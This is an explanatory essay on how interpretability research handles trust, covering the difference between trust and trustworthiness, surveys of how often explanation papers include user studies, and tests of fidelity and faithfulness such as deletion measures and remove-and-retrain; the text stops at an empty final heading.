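# What Interpretability Papers Measure When They Claim Increased Trustworthiness

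## Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

Interpretability research, also known as explainable AI or XAI, tries to show people how a trained machine learning model works or why it gave a particular output. Most modern models are hard to understand because they are large numerical functions. A neural network that scores loan applications, for example, may contain millions of numbers that were fitted to data rather than written by a programmer as rules. Some researchers build models simple enough to read directly, such as short decision trees. Others construct explanations for existing models.

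Trust is one of the reasons researchers give most often for explaining AI systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, names gaining users' trust as a main reason to produce explanations. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method, and 58.8% said enhancing trust was a goal.

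Trust is a person's belief that a model will do what they rely on it to do, held while accepting the risk that it will not. Trustworthiness is the model's actual capability to do it, whatever anyone believes. An explanation could plausibly change a person's trust without changing the model. If a bank attaches a chart of influential factors to its loan model, the loan officer's confidence may change, but the model has the same error rate and treats every applicant the same way as before. The usual argument that a model is more trustworthy because a method explains it is therefore invalid.

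Even careful writers confuse trust with trustworthiness. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of the field that describes trustworthiness as confidence that a model will act as intended, which is a good description of trust. The same confusion appears in measurement. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found users' ratings and behaviour used alongside precision and recall as measures of trustworthiness, with little theory to connect them.

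### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on one output. For a refused loan, it might give income a large weight and age a small one. A surrogate is a simple model that a researcher fits to the outputs of a complex one and shows to people in its place. For text, many methods highlight the words that supposedly decided the output. Language models can also write a chain of reasoning along with an answer, and readers often take the chain as an account of how the model reached the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network for features and circuits. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and researchers often find them with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Circuits are connected parts of the network that carry out a computation together.

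Any of these can be wrong about the model, and even an accurate explanation can describe a model that nobody should use. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of work on AI ethics principles, found that many papers assumed explainability would "build trust" and that few discussed whether the explanations were accurate.

### Vulnerability and contracts

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives the most careful definitions. It starts with a simple account of trust between people, in which A trusts B when A expects B to act in A's interests and is willing to be vulnerable to B's actions. Both parts of this definition need some adapting before they apply to a model.

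A person is vulnerable if the model's output could lead to something bad happening to them, and they see it as both bad and possible. A loan officer who acts on a credit score is vulnerable, since the applicant may default. Somebody paid a flat fee to look at film reviews and say whether a classifier seems reliable is hardly vulnerable. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that experiments that only ask people whether they trust a model on some trivial task evaluate neither trust nor trustworthiness. To see how much this rules out, they sorted the seven datasets of ERASER, a standard benchmark for interpretable language processing, by two rough criteria: whether the texts were long enough that a person would depend on the model's help, and whether a wrong answer would harm anyone. Two or three passed, including one that involves judging from a clinical trial report whether a treatment had an effect.

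The other half, looking after A's interests, is too vague to apply to software, so they replace it with a contract, meaning a stated behaviour that the person expects the model to uphold. In most papers, the implied contract is that the model will be correct. Other contracts are that it won't discriminate by race or that it will keep personal data private. Contracts also depend on context. Robert Hoffman, a psychologist whom they quote, was confident that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally confident that it would crash on long ones with many images. Whether he trusts the word processor therefore depends on which contract is meant.

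With H for the person, M for the model and C for the contract, the definitions are these:

- M is trustworthy to C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- H's trust in M to C is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it. That is, somebody could in theory change M's capability to maintain C and H's trust would change as a result. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted.

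Distrust works the same way. It is warranted when the model's inability to maintain the contract causes it.

### Trust that comes from a polished interface

The causal clause is the most important part of the definition, and an example from Jacovi and colleagues shows why. Suppose a user trusts a model to predict correctly because its interface looks polished. Polished interfaces and good models tend to occur together, since a well-funded team can afford both, so the user's rule of thumb may be right more often than not. But the trust is unwarranted, because it would not change if the model were damaged and the interface left alone. If the user had instead trusted the model because of its record of correct predictions, the damage would eventually have reduced that trust. Jacovi and colleagues also cite a study of a clinical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly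 raising their accuracy.

Trust in a good model can be unwarranted, as when a user trusts it because of its polished interface. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, condenses the scheme into a table with two rows (trusted, distrusted) and two columns (trustworthy, not trustworthy), in which trust in a trustworthy model counts as warranted. Miller adds that the trustworthiness must cause the trust. Without that condition, the table would count this user's trust as warranted. Finding high trust in an accurate model therefore doesn't show what caused that trust.

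An explanation, like an interface, can increase trust whether or not the model works. If a heat map over an X-ray would reassure a doctor just as much when the model was broken, the reassurance is unwarranted.

### A test in three steps

If warranted trust is trust that would change with the model, then the way to detect it is to change the model. Jacovi and colleagues propose to:

1. measure people's trust in the model;
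2. change the model's real trustworthiness, by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right;
3. measure trust again.

The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Suppose trust averages 80 out of 100 for a good model, and the experimenter then swaps in a model that fails on half the cases. If trust drops to 30, most of it depended on how good the model was, but if it drops only to 78, nearly all of it depended on something else. These estimates are only rough, because nobody has a rule for how far trust should fall with a given loss of accuracy, but a change near zero is hard to reconcile with warranted trust.

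Miller argues that every study of an explanation method must establish how trustworthy the model is. If that is unknown, a finding that method A produces higher trust than baseline B is meaningless, because a good method should lower trust whenever the model is worse than people first thought.

To credit an explanation method with any of the change, the experimenter also needs people who go through the same steps without the explanation. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, ran an experiment of about this shape, with different people seeing the different models. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's verdict on display, then filled in a trust questionnaire. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate; the worst was the best one retrained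 with its labels inverted. Some participants saw four highlighted words per tweet that really had driven the verdict, some saw words highlighted at random, and some saw no highlights. The 286 valid responses gave these mean trust ratings, to which the last column adds the gap between the best classifier and the worst:

| Highlighting | 97% accurate | 76% accurate | 3% accurate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
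| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Words that drove the verdict | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Random words | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

People trusted more accurate classifiers more, so some of their trust was warranted. The highlights don't seem to have contributed. If they had helped people tell a good classifier from a bad one, the gap in trust between the two would have widened. It narrowed slightly, but the differences between gaps are small relative to the spread of individual ratings, so we can conclude only that it did not widen. In the middle column, random highlights lowered a classifier's rating by 0.4 points although its verdicts were as good as before. People rated the classifier lower because of the explanation, which is unwarranted distrust by the causal definition.

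Trust tracked accuracy so well here because participants had just judged the same tweets themselves and could easily spot a wrong verdict. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier survey with a similar outcome, in which trust grew with experience of systems that were at least 70% accurate and fell for worse ones. Correctness on easy cases is about the most visible contract to users. A loan officer who sees one application at a time can't observe whether a model treats races differently across ten thousand of them, so replacing a fair model with a biased one might not change the officer's trust. To be useful there, an explanation would have to help the officer detect the bias.

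The inverted classifier also shows why the contract needs to be stated. It always gave the opposite answer to the best classifier, so it was exactly as predictable, and anyone who noticed could have been right 97% of the time by reversing its answers. Participants without highlights still rated its predictability at 2.1, compared with 3.2 for the best classifier, apparently because they were judging correctness instead.

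### Three aims for an explanation

Jacovi and colleagues replace the slogan that explanations increase trust with three legitimate aims, each relative to a stated contract: to make the model more trustworthy, to increase trust in a trustworthy model, and to increase distrust in an untrustworthy one.

Making a model more trustworthy often means retraining it after an explanation has exposed a fault. But an explanation can also help when the model stays the same. Suppose a classifier that scores loan applicants is right half the time, no better than a coin flip, but is usually right about one kind of applicant and usually wrong about another. An explanation that reveals this pattern lets the loan officer use the score for the first kind and ignore it for the second. Since the classifier's outputs haven't changed, strictly speaking only the classifier and explanation together can uphold a contract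 that the classifier alone could not.

Most papers aim only to raise trust. Visser and colleagues report that many XAI studies assume, explicitly or implicitly, that explainability increases trust. They call this assumption the "explainability-trust hypothesis", a term they borrow. Even the paper that introduced LIME, one of the first popular attribution methods, demonstrates an explanation that exposes a bad model but then describes the general benefit as getting humans to trust and use machine learning. Visser and colleagues think the field worries about disuse, where people ignore a system that would have helped them, and neglects overtrust. They trace this partly to the model of trust between people that XAI inherited, which treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable and leaves out the ability to notice reasons not to rely.

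Another motive for building trust is to increase adoption. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) starts from the observation that people are slow to adopt systems they do not trust, and suggests that even a non-transparent explanation will likely help instil confidence. This suggestion does not require that the model deserve the confidence.

Convenience probably also plays a part. A researcher can test for raised trust with one model and one questionnaire. Testing for warranted distrust requires a model known to be bad, which the researcher usually has to build. Showing improved trustworthiness requires measuring the model's behaviour before and after it is changed. According to Miller, most studies only collect ratings and count an increase as a success, usually with no way of knowing whether the participants should have trusted the model.

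### Trust and reliance

Many experimenters measure reliance, the observable behaviour of following a model's advice, instead of collecting ratings. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) ask researchers to distinguish reliance from trust, which they treat as an attitude, following John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 account of trust in automation. They compare two experiments on "trust". Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's advice, and found that explanations increased it. Cheng and colleagues showed people how a university admissions algorithm worked, measured trust with a survey scale, and found no effect. These results don't contradict each other, because Lai and Tan measured reliance while Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

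Trust and reliance can't be inferred from each other. People also rely on a system because they are busy or unsure of themselves, and they don't rely on a system they trust when they trust themselves more. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

The tweet experiment has a starker case, in which reported trust and behaviour moved in opposite directions. Papenmeier and colleagues also counted how often participants abandoned a correct label for the classifier's wrong one. With the 97% classifier, participants who saw accurate highlights did so in 36% of the available opportunities, compared with 6% for participants who saw no highlights. Yet the participants without highlights reported more trust (3.0 against 2.7). Someone who read only the questionnaires would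 conclude that the highlights had made people more cautious. The behavioural figure is shaky, because such an accurate classifier gave each participant only about one chance to follow it into an error, and the experimenters themselves call the measure ambiguous.

(The vocabulary is not uniform. Jacovi and colleagues keep "trust" for machines to which people attribute intentions and use "reliance" for dependence on plain objects, such as a stool. The contrast between attitude and behaviour is a different one, and it is the one that matters for reading experiments.)

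### Operationalization

Researchers cannot measure trust or trustworthiness directly, so they choose a concrete quantity to measure instead, called an operationalization. For trust, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) mentions survey scales, agreement with the system's outputs (especially the wrong ones) and users' estimates of the system's accuracy. Properties of explanations must also be operationalized. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most work either defines faithfulness informally, as reflecting the model's actual reasoning, or operationalizes it through tests such as perturbation checks, in which the experimenter alters the input and sees whether the output responds as the explanation would predict.

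A measure can capture a related concept instead of the intended one, as when a count of followed advice is used to measure an attitude. It can also fail to distinguish between related concepts. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a series of verdicts from a skin-cancer classifier and asked them to use sliders to rate each one for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. The correlations between the three ratings ranged from .87 to .93. A paper that reported only these participants' "trustworthiness" ratings would therefore have reported something nearly indistinguishable from their trust ratings.

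A measure may also cover only part of what it is meant to measure. Jacovi and colleagues point out that each formal definition of fairness captures a different aspect of the social requirement, and that no model can satisfy them all. A model can therefore pass a fairness test and still break the contract its users had in mind.

The failure that matters most for claims about trustworthiness is a measure that would have given the same result if the model had been bad, as with the polished interface. Checking for this failure means validating the measure by showing that it changes with what it is meant to measure under realistic conditions. Of the 43 papers in the review by Mehrotra and colleagues, 34 described no explicit attempt to verify or validate what they had measured.

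## How often papers test each kind of claim

Several groups of researchers have counted what papers on explanation test. Their estimates of the share of papers that include a study with people range from 0.7% to 22%. Most of this spread seems to come from differences in which papers they counted and how they searched them.

### Papers at the main machine learning conferences

Besides their questionnaire for practitioners, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They covered 2023 and 2024, although their breakdown by conference also has a column for ICLR 2025. They searched abstracts for keywords, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that mainly claimed to study explainability. The model then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 selected papers, including whether the paper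 claimed to conduct a user study with real humans.

Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method. They tested faithfulness more than any other property, with 56% claiming an experiment on it. Only 11% claimed a user study, and about 4% more claimed to simulate one. Since 76% claimed a concrete benefit, such as help with debugging a model or spotting a spurious correlation, at least 65% claimed a benefit without claiming a user study. Only 11% claimed to formally define interpretability or explainability, and without a precise objective it is hard to say what result would have counted against the method.

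All of these are counts of claims. Moshkovitz and colleagues didn't ask the language model to judge whether an experiment measures faithfulness, and they warn that a model may be unable to tell. The share of papers with a sound test of faithfulness is probably well below 56%.

They also checked the model's answers against their own for 25 randomly chosen pairs of a paper and a question, and agreed with it on 22 (88%). A sample that small is compatible with true agreement anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and it contains roughly one pair for each question. Even a 12% error rate would be serious for something as rare as a user study. If the model wrongly marked 12% of papers as having a user study, the measured rate would be 12% even if no paper had one. The measured rate was 11%, so the model must make this error less than 12% of the time, but the check is too small to show how much less.

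The 34 practitioners and researchers, most of them academics, had similar habits. Twenty of them (58.8%) wanted their explanations to enhance trust. When asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, four of the 34 (11.8%) mentioned a user study. So at least 16 of those who wanted to enhance trust reported no user study, though some may have studied trust separately and not considered it a check on correctness. The most common check, used by 15 people, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility.

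Eight of the 34 (23.5%) did not evaluate correctness. Five of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, which is a poor way to detect unexpected model behavior. Yet 26 of the 34 reported that the method had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues end with a checklist for future papers, which gives "helps trust" as an example of a claim too vague to make.

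### The 0.7% figure

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a far lower rate in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of papers and preprints, and found 18,254 whose title or abstract contained terms such as "explainable AI". A second search added terms for human testing and returned 253. The team read those, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

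The 0.7% is a lower bound, and probably a very loose one. The second search matched only abstracts that contained a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Phrases such as "user study" and "we surveyed 40 radiologists" do not match, and the search also misses papers that mention their experiments on people only in the body. The calculation then counts no human studies among the 18,001 papers that the team did not read.

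Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would rise only to 7%. But ten is an arbitrary limit, and the true share would be 11% if roughly one in ten of the unread papers (about 1,880) contained a human study, which is plausible. Reading a random sample of 200 of them would have done much to settle the question. Suh and colleagues also state that of every 1,000 papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than eight provide empirical validation. The survey doesn't support this, since the team read none of those papers.

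Other reviews suggest that the search missed a lot. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) analysed 100 publications on user studies of explainability in just one broad class of software, so the entire field probably has more than 128.

The same survey provides stronger evidence about the 237 on-topic papers that did use terms for human testing. Nearly half of them, 109, contained no human evaluation. Some of these compared their method's output with labels that people had written earlier, or used data from people to train the model. Others argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test.

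### Reconciling the counts

An older survey, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), gives the highest figure. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched titles at 12 computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and reviewed the papers by hand. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, 22% included a user study, and the yearly share stayed near 20%. About a quarter of those studies involved experts in the relevant domain, so about 5% of the papers tested an explanation on people who might use it professionally. A third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable.

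| Survey | Papers counted | How it detected human studies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method, from 12 conferences, 2014–2020 | Researchers reviewed each paper | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, main survey | 617 on explainability, from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | A language model answered a question about each paper | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, additional check | 79 from CVPR and 108 from ACL, 2025 | The same | 19–20% |
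| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mention explainable AI or similar terms | Search of titles and abstracts, then reading of 253 papers | 0.7% |

The third row explains much of the difference between the first two. Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their own procedure to CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language processing conference, both of which are among the 12 that Nauta and colleagues searched. The resulting rate was close to the older survey's. User studies therefore seem to be rarer at the general machine learning conferences, and the drop from 22% to 11% is weak evidence of a decline over time. Both surveys leave out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

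The last row also has a very different denominator. It includes every paper that mentions explainable AI in its abstract, and presumably many of these applied a standard explanation tool to a medical or financial model without studying explanation itself. Such papers seldom test their explanations in any way. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) reviewed 187 application papers that called their model explainable or interpretable. It counted any experiment on the explanations as an evaluation, even a case study, and found none in 152 of the papers (81%). Of the 102 papers that used only the popular attribution library SHAP, 92 had no evaluation.

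The rate across all papers that mention explainable AI may therefore be below 11%, though it is probably well above 0.7%. For papers about explanation at major AI conferences, 10% to 20% is a fair estimate.

The surveys also differ on which properties papers test when they don't involve people. Nauta and colleagues sorted quantitative tests by 12 properties of a good explanation. Papers most often tested agreement with prior knowledge (plausibility) and agreement between the explanation's predictions and the model's (roughly, fidelity). They tested faithfulness to the model's reasoning less often. Seventy-three papers tested exactly one property, often plausibility. The low rank of faithfulness looks inconsistent with the 56% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found for it, but some of the difference may come from naming, since a paper that claims to test "faithfulness" may have measured fidelity.

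### What counts as a user study

These surveys count a weak study with human participants the same as a strong one. Of the 128 human studies Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and one that was obviously worse, for example because it had grammatical errors.

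Even a larger study may use too weak a comparison. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) observe that most studies compare the proposed explanation with no explanation. They argue that almost any explanation will win this comparison, since most explanations raise satisfaction whether or not they are correct. If so, a user study of this kind would produce a positive result for a broken model as well as a good one.

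None of the 20 questions in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues covers whether a paper tested its method on a model known to be bad, and the yes-or-no score that Suh and colleagues gave each paper doesn't record this either. The share of papers that could have detected unwarranted trust must be smaller than the share with a user study, but we can't tell from these surveys how much smaller.

### Recommendation systems

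Researchers who work on recommendation systems, which suggest products or films, often say that explanations will earn users' trust. *Explainable Recommendation* (2018), a survey of the area, lists "trustworthiness" among the ways an explanation can influence users, alongside persuasiveness and satisfaction. This again confuses trustworthiness with trust. According to the survey, recommendations are easy to score with standard measures of how well a system predicts ratings or ranks items, but evaluating the explanations "remains a significant problem". The reliable method it describes is to show real users recommendations with and without explanations and compare the results.

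*Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), a review by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of how papers in this area back up their claims of explainability, found that they strongly favoured tests of system correctness over tests of effectiveness. Tests of correctness check that a system matches its designers' specification, and tests of effectiveness check that it works as intended in the real world. Werner (2025) reports in *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* that 88% of papers used case studies and 63% compared systems with one another, while 19% surveyed people and 4% evaluated a system in operation. A paper could use several approaches.

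The 4% is striking because recommendation is one of the easier areas in which to run a live test. A shop can show explanations to half its customers and watch what they do, although academic researchers often have no shop to experiment on. The pattern seems to have lasted. *Assessing the Quality of Data-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Petraitytė and Slotkienė, 2026) reviewed work from 2021 to 2026 and still found a heavy reliance on system-oriented metrics and too little evaluation by people. CSET cautions that its results may not carry over to other areas of research.

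### From abstract to measurement

Individual papers show how a concern with trust turns into the measurement of something else. Hatwell, Gaber and Azad (2020), in *Ada-WHIPS*, start their abstract from the point that medical practitioners need to see the reasoning behind a computer-aided diagnosis in order to build trust in it. Their method takes a classifier made of many small decision trees and extracts one short rule to explain each diagnosis. Mainali and Weber describe the three quantities used to evaluate the rules:

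- Coverage is the fraction of new cases to which the rule applies.
- Precision is the fraction of those cases that a person applying the rule properly would classify correctly.
- Stability is (n + 1)/(m + K), where m is the number of cases the rule covers, n is the number of those it gets right, and K is the number of possible classes.

When there are two possible diagnoses, a rule that correctly diagnoses the only patient it covers has a stability of 2/3, while a rule that correctly diagnoses all 98 patients it covers has a stability of 99/100. Both rules have 100% precision, but the stability formula usefully gives a lower score to a rule supported by little evidence.

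These are sensible ways to grade a rule, but none of them measures a doctor's trust, and a rule from a bad model can score well on all three. Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to a particular scanner, and the classifier has learned to recognize the scanner instead of the disease. A rule that names the scanner would cover many of the hospital's patients and be right about most of them, but it would fail at another hospital.

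Amich and Eshete (2021) begin the abstract of *EG-Booster* by questioning whether machine learning is trustworthy enough for security-critical settings. They use explanations to improve attacks on a model, because knowing which features influenced an output helps an attacker choose which parts of the input to alter. They report how often the altered inputs fool the model. This bears on trustworthiness if the contract is that the model should withstand tampering, because the attack would succeed more often against a more fragile model. They also introduce a stability metric, which Mainali and Weber describe as the similarity between the model's predictions for the same altered sample after the attack, so a model that the attack fooled in the same way every time would get a perfect score.

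## Fidelity and faithfulness

A surrogate is a simple model that stands in for a complex one, and its fidelity is how often the two give the same output. Faithfulness is a stronger property that requires an explanation to identify what caused the complex model's output. High fidelity does not establish faithfulness, because two models can reach the same outputs in different ways.

### Same answers, different reasons

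Let B be the model and E the surrogate. For each input x, count 1 if E(x) and B(x) differ and 0 if they are the same. The expected disagreement, L(E, B), is the average of this count over the population of inputs, and

fidelity = 1 − L(E, B).

If a surrogate for a loan model gives the same verdict as the model on 970 of 1,000 applicants, its estimated fidelity is 97%. That makes it a good predictor of the model's verdicts on similar applicants. But fidelity doesn't measure whether those verdicts are correct, so a perfect copy of a terrible model scores 100%. A fidelity figure also needs a baseline. If the model approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has 95% fidelity but explains none of the refusals.

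Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even perfect fidelity can mislead. Their proof needs only two features. Users want the model to rely on x₁ and never on x₂, which might stand for race. In the population, x₁ follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero) and x₂ always equals x₁. The model and the surrogate are:

- B outputs 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.
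- E outputs 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Since x₁ and x₂ are equal, one is at least zero exactly when the other is. B and E therefore always give the same output, so L(E, B) is 0 and fidelity is 100%. But B uses only the prohibited feature, x₂, and E uses only the permitted one, x₁, so someone who reads E will wrongly conclude that the model ignores x₂.

Now suppose the two features become independent, perhaps because the bank opens in another country, and that each is still positive half the time. B and E agree when both features are at least zero or both are negative, and each case has probability 1/4. Agreement falls to one half although neither function has changed, so the perfect score depended on how the features were related in the population as much as on the model. For normally distributed features with correlation ρ, agreement is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 95.5% at a correlation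 of 0.99, 85.6% at 0.9 and 66.7% at 0.5.

If B and E give the same output for every real person, the contract determines whether it matters which feature B uses. If the contract is that the model won't use race, B breaks it, and the breach isn't visible in E. If the contract is that people of different races will get similar outcomes, E breaks it as badly as B because their outputs are identical, but a reader may not notice because x₁ looks innocent.

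Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. If the best surrogate E, which may use any feature, disagrees with B on a share L(E, B) of cases, then a surrogate that leaves out the prohibited features will disagree with B on at most L(E, B) + 2r + a. The term r is the share of cases on which the best model without those features differs from B, and a is the extra disagreement from also keeping the features out of the simple rules that explain that model. If L(E, B) is 1%, r is 1% and a is 0.5%, the surrogate without the prohibited features has a fidelity of at least 96.5%. Misleading explanations with high fidelity therefore exist whenever the permitted features contain enough information to reconstruct the prohibited ones.

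### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students to test whether such explanations mislead people who know the subject. They first asked the students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The top features to leave out were race and gender, and the top features to include were previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court.

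They then used data on about 32,000 defendants in US state courts to build a deliberately untrustworthy classifier, a set of if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted. It was 83% accurate. They also built three surrogates for it, each with a different selection of these features. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

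| What the student saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The three surrogates differ by 1.6 percentage points in fidelity and by 78 points in trust. The students' written reasons suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender, even though the instructions had warned them that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. Fidelity would not have helped anyone choose between the surrogates, because on a test set of about 8,000 defendants, the fidelity gap between the surrogate that revealed the use of race and the most trusted one is fewer than 60 people.

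The 41 students were split into four groups of about ten, so 9.1% is presumably one student out of eleven. The difference between 9.1% and 88% is still too large to attribute to chance, but one or two students could account for the difference between 70% and 88%. The question was also hypothetical, so the students had nothing to lose by trusting the model.

More importantly, the study had no trustworthy model for comparison. All four groups judged the same bad classifier, so the experiment could not measure how much trust would have changed with a different model. For Surrogate 3, it is fairly clear that trust would have changed little. If a classifier's real rules were exactly those of Surrogate 3, its users would see the same page as the students who saw Surrogate 3, except that the stated fidelity would be 100% instead of 98.2%. They would have almost no basis for trusting the classifier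 more, so most of the trust that Surrogate 3 produces is unwarranted.

Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six students a tool for exploring several explanations of the classifier, which let them ask, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. The sample is very small, but the result makes sense because an explanation that answers a question about race has to mention race.

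### Deletion tests

To test faithfulness, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the output changes. In the two-feature example, it would be enough to alter x₂ and leave x₁ alone, which would change B's output in many cases but never E's. Deletion tests apply this idea to explanations of single outputs, such as highlighted words.

The standard measures for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, the paper behind the benchmark of that name. Let x be the text, r the highlighted words, and m(x) the probability the model gives to the answer it originally chose. Then

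- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 90% probability of being negative, and the explanation highlights "terrible". If the probability drops to 30% when that word is removed, comprehensiveness is 0.6. If the probability is 85% when the input is only "terrible", sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

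Many methods score every word instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also report scores for random words, since deleting half of any text will probably affect the output. On film reviews, words chosen by LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. Words chosen by attention weights, which govern how much each word contributes to the model's internal summary of the text, scored 0.129.

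On reports of clinical trials, attention weights matched the passages that people had marked as evidence far better than any other method did, but deleting the words with the highest weights changed the output no more than deleting random words. This may be partly because the classifier was poor at the task. Still, an explanation can look right to an expert (plausibility) and have no detectable connection to the output.

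The two measures can also conflict. If a review contains both "terrible" and "dreadful", either word may be enough for a negative verdict, so highlighting only one of them gives excellent sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar conflict between sufficiency and a third measure, the fraction of important words that an experimenter must delete to flip the decision. Explanations with the best score on that measure may have the worst sufficiency. Researchers who report only one measure may have chosen the one that makes their results look better.

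### Strange inputs and retrained models

The main objection to deletion is that it creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A model may fail on an altered image because the image is unfamiliar, whether or not the missing pixels mattered.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested how much of a classifier's loss of accuracy on altered images comes from the images being unfamiliar. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a uniform colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the useful information, so most of the original fall must have come from their unfamiliarity.

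Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, the experimenter removes the method's highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new classifiers on the altered images and measures their accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the method has identified the informative pixels. In their tests on three large image collections, several popular methods, including plain gradients (which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel), did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only two approaches, both of which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat random choice.

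Retraining has a serious drawback, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, because the explanation was about the original classifier and not the new one. In the two-feature example, the correlation that undermines fidelity also undermines this test. If we remove x₂ and retrain, the new model will use x₁ with no loss of accuracy, so the test would rate x₂ as unimportant even though B used only x₂.

Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset to argue for retraining, and it illustrates the same problem. Only 4 of its 16 features carry information about the label. When they deleted the other 12 first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. They conclude that deletion without retraining makes a worthless ranking look good. But by their formula all 16 features share a source of noise, and a linear model fitted to such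 data will generally put weight on the 12 uninformative features to cancel it. Retraining correctly showed that these features carry no information about the label, but it hid the original model's dependence on them.

*GANMEX* (2020) makes this point about ROAR in general, describing it as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset. Other papers have found ways in which ROAR scores can mislead. According to *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), the retrained model gains extra cues from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method always removes the outline of a bird, for instance, the model can use the shape of the hole to identify the bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry explanations.

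Experimenters must choose between testing the right model on strange inputs and testing a different model on familiar ones. When the question is whether a particular model is trustworthy, testing that model seems more important than using familiar inputs, provided that the experimenter includes a random baseline and chooses realistic replacements, such as another applicant's income instead of a blank.

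### Randomizing the model

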